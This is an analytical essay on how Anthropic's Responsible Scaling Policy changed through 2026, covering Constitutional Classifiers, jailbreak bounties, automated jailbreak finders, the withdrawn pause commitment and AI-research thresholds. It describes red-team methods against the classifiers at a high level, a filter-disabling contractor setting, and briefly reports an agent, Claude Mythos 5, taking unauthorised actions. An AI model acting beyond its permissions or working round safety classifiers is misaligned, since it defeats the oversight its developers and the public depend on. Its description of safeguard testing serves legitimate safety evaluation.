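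The policy already had a procedure for cases where Anthropic wasn't ready to meet the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, provided they shared the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Without such measures, Anthropic would have had to restrict the model. Because Anthropic narrowed the standard, it didn't have to show that it met the old one, and outsiders cannot tell whether it could have.

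In Anthropic's favour, some of the controls it announced with ASL-3 also make theft by an employee harder, even if the policy no longer requires that protection. The company limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which are very large files, and required a second person to authorise certain kinds of access.

If Anthropic's stated reason is the whole story, the old footnote was misjudged. If the company found that it could not meet the footnote's requirement in time, either the requirement was unworkable or Anthropic would have missed it. None of these possibilities reflects well on the insiders who wrote the footnote, since a developer knows far better than any outsider how many of its employees need to work with the weights and how hard it is to guard the weights against them.

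### The safeguards that Anthropic built on time

Most of ASL-3 took effect as planned. In 2023 Anthropic had predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" and might become relevant "in the next year or two", and they became relevant after 20 months.

Anthropic applied the higher safety level to Claude Opus 4 because of the burden of proof it had taken on in October 2024. The company concluded that it could no longer rule out that a model had passed CBRN-3, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 had done so. In this case the vaguer rule was more cautious than the fixed tests it had replaced. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 the same day as Opus 4.

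To deploy a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to build several layers of defence, so that later layers might catch what earlier ones missed. It also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within acceptable risk, and explain how the protections would work when a partner company hosted the model. Anthropic set no minimum number of hours for expert attacks and no pass mark, reasoning that the right figure depends on how well it can monitor use and how quickly it can fix a weakness.

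Anthropic went on to build safeguards much like those on the list it had dropped in 2024 as too prescriptive. In 2023 it had named "classifiers or similar technologies" to detect attempts at misuse, and had asked for test attacks by experts, special access for vetted users and quick repairs. It suggested, for example, repairing a weakness in half the time someone would realistically need to cause a catastrophe with it. The insiders knew in 2023 roughly which protections would be feasible two years later, although they had not yet invented the specific classifiers.

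In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals begun in 2026, Anthropic credits the policy with forcing different departments to work together on ASL-3. Anthropic is praising its own rule, and it would presumably have built some defences against weapons misuse without it. But the order of events fits the claim, since Anthropic specified the protections, spent months developing and attacking them, and then switched them on with the first model for which it could not rule out the need for them.

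### How the classifiers work

The central safeguard is a system that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. It starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the model should, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

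A language model uses these rules to write large numbers of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Anthropic varies them, for instance by rephrasing or translating them, and adds ordinary harmless material so that the classifiers learn not to block everything that mentions a virus. It then trains two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request before the main model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely it is that the answer as a whole is becoming harmful. If the estimate is too high, the system stops the answer. When Anthropic learns of a new threat, it can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

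The system mainly targets universal jailbreaks. A novice trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions, and a jailbreak that works on only one gives limited help. Anthropic's testers therefore usually had to get detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

### The tests before and after activation

Anthropic first invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to attack a prototype that guarded its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. It offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was too expensive to run, so this result did not show that a usable system would be as strong.

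Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it automatically on 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by a language model. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal in 260 requests. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it without them.

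A 4.4% success rate is low for a single attempt but less reassuring against a patient attacker. If each attempt at a question had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 89% (1 − 0.956⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an account that keeps triggering the classifiers should attract attention. The calculation still shows why ASL-3 also required monitoring and quick repairs, since filters alone would eventually let something through.

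In February 2025 Anthropic opened the system to the public in an eight-level challenge. HackerOne, which runs such bounties, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and the other two combined several methods. Anthropic therefore knew three months before it had to rely on the system that the version practical enough to use had a universal weakness.

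Anthropic ran another bounty on the ASL-3 safeguards just before activating them, which it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The programme closed on 18 May, four days before the release of Opus 4. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic also gave two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, direct access to the classifiers' scores, which ordinary attackers lack. The testers could see how close an attack had come to getting through and refine it. Anthropic found that prolonged work of this kind uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. This is some evidence against the strict form of the insider-knowledge claim, because people who had not trained the model became better at judging its safeguards once they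 had access.

### How robust the classifiers are in 2026

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a second generation of the system. In the first generation, the output classifier judged an answer without seeing the question, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in context. The new "exchange" classifier reads both. To reduce computation, a lightweight classifier first screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. Anthropic also trained simple detectors on the main model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, and combined them with the separate classifiers.

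The resulting system refused 0.05% of production traffic. It needed one-fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' own baseline, an exchange classifier that checks everything. That baseline was not the 2025 system. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody obtained answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This result does not rule out attacks that fully answered some of the eight.

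Automated attacks have since made the hours of human testing less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute developed an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks that works even when the attacker can see only whether the system blocks a request. UK AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human attacks with only one complete success. The institute works with companies on defences against such methods before criminals develop similar ones.

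In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounties combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic compared the automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. It used the same eight questions and three generations of deployed classifiers, for 24 pairs of question and classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. Anthropic reported on 19 October that the automated system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

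The company published more in November, when it named the system Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes one of the bounties. In 430 hours of work over more than seven weeks, testers found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic also tested Anvil on its cybersecurity safeguards. Anvil got past them in all 24 combinations of task and model that the company tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

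The biological comparison ranks attackers against each other, so it doesn't measure the share of attacks that would actually help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also wrote and graded the test. Even so, the result weakens the earlier evidence. If a machine can find a worse weakness in two days than people found in weeks, a bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak shows mainly that its participants did not find one. The ASL-3 standard requires protection against attackers with "realistic access levels and resources", and those resources grow as capable models become widely available. But Anthropic can now look for weaknesses continuously and repair them before others discover them. Whether attackers or Anthropic gain more depends on whether attackers can build something comparable and how fast Anthropic repairs weaknesses.

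Anthropic has kept the protections in its current policy, version 3.4, where it promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It adds in the Roadmap that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The minimum is therefore fixed at the robustness of the 2025 system, while attacks continue to improve.

In the most serious known failure, roughly 50,000 contractors had access to models without the biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They needed no jailbreak, because a setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so nobody could review the flagged exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them without adequate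 screening, and Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms. ASL-3 allows lighter safeguards for trusted users only where other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logs, give equivalent assurance. For these contractors the vetting was weak and the logs were missing. Anthropic had written that requirement and knew how to meet it, so this part of ASL-3 belongs under "missed".

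## Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise to pause alone, February 2026

Until February 2026, every edition of the RSP contained a promise not to train or release a model until the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February, nine months after it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards. In version 3.0, it agreed to delay a model only under conditions that depend on its competitors, and it turned its most demanding requirements for future models into recommendations for the whole industry.

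### How the competitor clause grew

The old promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, but the competitor clause of October 2024 extended it to cases where an ordinary commercial rival was careless enough to create a serious risk. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many readers thought they were binding.

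| Version | What Anthropic promised | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause before a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards | Exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Exception if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay its most capable models | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
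| 3.1 (April 2026) | Also to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases | Anthropic's own judgement |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises delays only for "highly capable" models, those that could do the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and deployment until it has done so or no longer has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must match their level of safety and delay until it does.

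The new wording also changes what Anthropic must do when it cannot tell how well a rival protects a dangerous model. Under the 2024 clause it had to pause, because it had no grounds for using the exception, but version 3.0 lets it carry on because it lacks the "strong evidence" that would require a delay. Anthropic writes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which situation applies. A single competitor with weak safeguards also releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

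Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to delay a model that is dangerous only because it can help with weapons. A table in the policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of requests, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon. The 2025 rules would have required it to specify safeguards for this threshold and put them in place before proceeding.

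Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and it took on new duties to publish. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why their benefits justify that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. Anthropic must also grade its own progress towards the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it describes those goals as "not hard commitments".

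Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the new policy. GovAI guesses that Anthropic may think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through these weapons.

### What the biology tests could not settle

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said it had originally hoped the thresholds would force its staff to build safeguards on time. This worked for ASL-3. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, it could present the evidence to governments and other companies and persuade them to act. This largely failed because the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

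Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, either. A model might answer difficult written questions about viruses and still be of little use to a novice whose experiments keep failing. Anthropic therefore supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

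The delay matters most when a trial finds that a model gives novices little dangerous help, because a newer and stronger model may give more. At the growth rate that Anthropic estimated in 2024, effective compute would rise about sixfold during a six-month trial, so a slow trial can hardly ever show that current models are safe. A finding that the older model does give dangerous help remains useful, since the newer one can probably do the same.

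Insiders were well placed to avoid this measurement error, since they designed and ran the tests. Anthropic partly corrected it in October 2024 by taking on the burden of proof, which led the company to protect Claude Opus 4 despite the ambiguity. So the ambiguity alone did not make the pause commitment impossible to follow. It did mean that Anthropic might have to pause on suspicion, with little evidence to persuade anyone else to do the same.

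### Security levels and slow governments

Anthropic could act on a suspicion in 2025 because it could build the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. It doubts that it will be able to do the same for higher levels. As an example, it cites RAND's report on protecting model weights, which defines five security levels. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

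RAND published that report in May 2024. Anthropic issued the second edition of its policy five months later with the pause commitment still in it, and kept the commitment through both amendments of 2025. The finding was therefore available well before Anthropic changed its mind in February 2026. By then, RAND's assessment of what was "currently" the case was 21 months old.

SL5 is also stricter than the standard Anthropic recommends. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic asks the industry for security roughly in line with SL4, both for AI that could help create new kinds of biological weapons and for AI that automates research. GovAI describes SL4 as protection against theft by states and equates it with the ASL-4 security standard in the old policy. So RAND's statement about SL5 does not show that SL4 is out of reach.

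Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, offers better support for Anthropic's position. The company's leaders thought models might reach the next thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He knows Anthropic's systems and schedule, so his opinion deserves weight, but outsiders can't check it.

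Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help. It therefore judged the technical difficulty correctly, and its main error about security was to expect too much political support, although it may also have underestimated how soon it would need the safeguards.

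The complaint about slow government action is political too. Anthropic can point to some success, since California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. But no government required Anthropic's rivals to pause if Anthropic did, and the political mood in the United States had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Training frontier models gives a company no special ability to predict such political changes. GovAI adds that if stronger regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

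The political situation changed again within months. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that discussion of safety had yet to make meaningful progress at the federal level. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord in favor of industry-wide steps similar to his own plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

### The arguments against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protection, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

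Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of a forecast, before any rival had taken advantage of a pause. The competitor clause would have covered much of the problem, because it already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. The collective action problem explains why Anthropic wanted an exception, but Anthropic already had that one. The February change let it continue without first having to show that the exception applied.

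The forecast also conflicts with another part of Anthropic's strategy. If rivals copy responsible practices, as Amodei argues, a pause might spread as well. Anthropic can reply that a rival gives up little by copying a classifier, whereas a pause gives the rival a chance to get ahead. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits the strategy to practices that do not slow a company down much.

GovAI thinks a pause could have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. But Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of early 2026, pausing with only ambiguous evidence would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. The biology tests matter to this disagreement because a company that pauses needs convincing evidence to show those that have not.

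Karnofsky also argued that the old rules discouraged honest assessment. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have triggered extremely expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to declare that a model had done so. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. With those consequences removed, he expected the people writing Risk Reports to find it easier to describe a danger as they saw it.

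The incentive he describes exists because the company that a pause would hurt also decides whether one is necessary. Anthropic could have given that decision to an outside body. Instead, it withdrew the promise and kept the decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covered a "highly capable" model and its public version omitted important information.

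Karnofsky's account of 2023 bears directly on the insider-knowledge claim. Before he joined Anthropic, he worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies and promoted ambitious targets. He did so partly because he assumed that the companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would object to unrealistic targets. Anthropic still adopted targets that he now considers far out of reach. Its staff may have misjudged the difficulty, or they may have seen it and expected to revise the policy later.

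### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", and it still believes that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted far more public criticism. But GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it came to view the change more favourably after studying the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the competitor clause when the time came. Using the clause would have given it a reason to play down how much its own models added to the risk. GovAI preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

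That verdict depends on what happens next. GovAI worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency, and it noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress. It also thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models.

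Other critics were angrier because they had understood the promise to be firm. One recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. He had always expected large revisions, and thought people should judge a change on its merits.

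Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy, so it did not break the written rules. The complaint about what its employees said is harder to answer. A company that benefits from a reputation for making binding commitments, for example when recruiting, has some duty to correct people who think those commitments are more binding than they are. GovAI found that Anthropic had failed to do this.

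The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's record justifies much trust. Amodei wrote in November that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. He also considers the standard Anthropic hopes to raise its rivals to "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the good example Anthropic sets does little to make up for the speed it adds to the race.

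### Four amendments between April and July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. In version 3.1 it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification. The change is modest, because a company can strongly consider pausing and then decide against it. In version 3.2 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which partly answers the objection that Anthropic judges itself.

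Version 3.3, issued on 26 May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The table compares the February wording with that of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the May definition.

| Element | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps to make and use a weapon | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to use |
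| Who uses it | For example, a team with moderate resources and expert support | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Point of comparison | None given | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic said the new wording more closely matches the danger it is worried about. The wording is less vague than "significantly helps", which set no clear level of help. It also lowers the amount of harm required, which brings more weapons within the definition, but requires the model to do more. A model that halved the time an expert team needed might have crossed the February threshold, but it would not cross the new one if the team still had to recruit a leading specialist. Evaluators can't run the complete test, because that would mean making the weapon,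 so they still have to judge from partial tests, which is how the ambiguity arose.

In version 3.4, issued on 8 July, Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to see complete Risk Reports. In February it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. It now must show them to at least 200 people, while the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information about risk is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. This is plausible, especially for details that would help someone steal a model. But Anthropic had relied on its employees as a check, since those who read the full report could object if the public version left out too much, and fewer of them can now do so. To partly compensate, Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version and try to explain each one briefly.

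### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic continued to argue against a pause by one company. In June, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that such a pause would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation that was needed. Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

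In August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its risks. The report covered "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and generating data but which Anthropic had no plans to release to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was meanwhile slowing the release of Astra.

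About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

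These measures did not satisfy the company's critics. In mid-November, a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some accused it of pushing the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement. The promise Anthropic withdrew in February had been its firmest assurance that it would slow down if the danger grew.

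On 30 November Amodei announced two further delays, which some news reports treated as one. First, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that guard against misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Second, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that no incident had prompted this second delay.

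The release pause resembles the old commitment. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic could not release a dangerous model until its safeguards were adequate, and in November it held back new models because it judged its safeguards inadequate. CyberScoop mentions hacking among the worries. If hacking was a reason for the pause, Anthropic paused releases because of a danger for which its current policy has no threshold.

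Observers disagree about how much the delays matter. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Both could be right, since a delay that loses a company sales may do little to slow the technology.

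A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given outside organisations, including METR, the kind of access employees have, so they may be able to tell whether a pause is real.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind it. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that a short pause must do serious commercial damage.

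The November decision shows that Anthropic withdrew more of its promise in February than its argument required. It can evidently hold back a release until its classifiers improve, whatever its rivals do, so it could have kept a binding promise to do that and made only longer pauses depend on competitors. The decision doesn't refute the February argument, which was about a pause that might last for years while Anthropic waited for security that no company could build alone. A delay of some weeks doesn't test that, and Anthropic wasn't clearly acting alone, since OpenAI had also slowed a release and paused some training during the year.

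Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, but he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He attaches no condition about competitors, so this is a promise to pause alone, and its only threshold is the company's own belief. By the reasoning Anthropic gave in February, stopping in that case would leave the field to less careful developers.

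## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic added this threshold in October 2024 and reworded it four times in the next 21 months. In November 2026 it determined that it had met the threshold.

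Anthropic wanted advance notice of recursive self-improvement because it might make capabilities grow faster than the company could test them or develop safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic also thought that skill at AI research might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields. Its current policy gives weapons development, robotics and energy as examples.

### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

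Under the 2024 wording, the threshold would be met if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or if the growth of effective compute accelerated dramatically. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average 2018–2024 progress within a single year. It had estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year over that period, so this meant growth of about 1,200-fold in one year (35 × 35).

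A company could automate its most junior research jobs long before its overall progress doubled, so it made little sense to treat the two as one threshold. In March 2025, version 2.1 split them into AI R&D-4, for automating entry-level research work, and AI R&D-5, for dramatic acceleration. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security.

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced both earlier thresholds with a single one, for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model's ability to do everything an entry-level researcher does no longer triggered any duty on its own. Anthropic therefore no longer had to write the case that AI R&D-4 had required, identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

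Anthropic has kept part of that work in another form. It now recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will. It plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them, in its Risk Reports. It also writes that "it may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. AI R&D-4 was an earlier threshold of this kind, but it proved hard to measure.

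| Version | What Anthropic looked for | Difficulty with the previous wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, or two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | No threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two developments, as separate thresholds | Two very different levels of ability in one threshold |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Full automation or dramatic acceleration of top research teams | Entry-level threshold increasingly hard to rule out |
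| 3.1 (April 2026) | Full substitution for Anthropic's researchers, or twice the progress expected without significant help from AI | "Doubling" could refer to capabilities or to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest pace sustained without such help | Steady or slowing progress could count as acceleration |

The full-substitution test is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This test is fairly clear, and nobody has argued that a current model passes it. The disputes are about what it means for progress to double.

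### Why 81 is twice as fast as 9

In version 3.0, Anthropic described a doubling of the pace of progress as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this phrase ambiguous, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies that it refers to progress in capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A company that progresses twice as fast achieves two years' growth in one year, which is 81-fold (9 × 9).

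AI that helps with research does not directly supply more chips. If computing power still triples in a year, algorithms have to contribute the remaining factor of 27. They normally improve threefold in a year, and 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, so algorithmic progress has to run at three times its normal pace.

Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Someone who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour.

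Under this model, doubling researchers' productivity in Anthropic's example would make algorithms progress only 1.41 times as fast, so they would improve 4.7-fold in a year instead of threefold. With three times the computing power, effective compute would grow about 14-fold, far short of 81-fold. The overall pace would be only 21% faster than normal. To triple the pace of algorithmic progress, AI would have to make researchers nine times as productive.

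The figure of nine depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for three-quarters of the result, researchers would need to be only about 4.3 times as productive. Even if experiments didn't matter at all, doubling productivity would bring only 27-fold growth, which is one and a half times the normal pace. The distinction Anthropic drew in version 3.1 is therefore large under any version of the model.

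Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months of doubled progress, researchers would have to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models speed them up about twelvefold. Such reports are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help.

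Anthropic said the April clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but conceded in the changelog that some of the changes to this threshold were substantive. One of them changed the point of comparison from the average progress of 2018–2024 to the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If that expected progress is close to the ninefold growth in the example, the growth required fell from about 1,200-fold to 81-fold. Ninefold is only an illustration, however, so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic moved the threshold.

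### Faster than what?

Another weakness of the April wording was that it compared actual progress with what progress would have been without AI's help. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year. Then chips become scarce and good ideas run out, so that it would grow only threefold a year without AI's help, but with that help it keeps growing ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise be, because threefold growth would take two years to produce a ninefold increase, even though the observed growth rate hasn't changed.

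Anthropic decided in July that such a case should not count, because the trend might simply continue. Progress must now also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Anthropic also tightened the final condition, which in April required only that a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration and now requires that this seem likely. In the changelog, Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

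The July change fits that purpose, but it makes the result depend more on how Anthropic explains its past progress. If growth rose from ninefold to 27-fold a year because of better hardware and more staff, and stayed there for three generations, Anthropic would need 729-fold growth (27 × 27) to meet the threshold, instead of 81-fold. If Anthropic attributed the same rise to AI, the comparison would still be with ninefold growth. Anthropic makes that attribution itself, using data it mostly keeps private.

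### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the entry-level threshold, which the company dropped two weeks later. It added that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

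METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how subjective Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 was. The model did so well on Anthropic's tests that the results no longer showed whether it was below the threshold, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees used the model for research every day and probably knew its weaknesses better than anyone outside the company. But 16 is a small sample, and they were judging whether their own employer had to accept an extra duty.

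When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every clearly more capable model. It published one for Opus 4.6, and so did much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. This made it less important in practice to settle whether the model had crossed it. The old threshold could also be useful even when nobody could measure it well, because doubt about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it prompted the company to examine how the model might misbehave.

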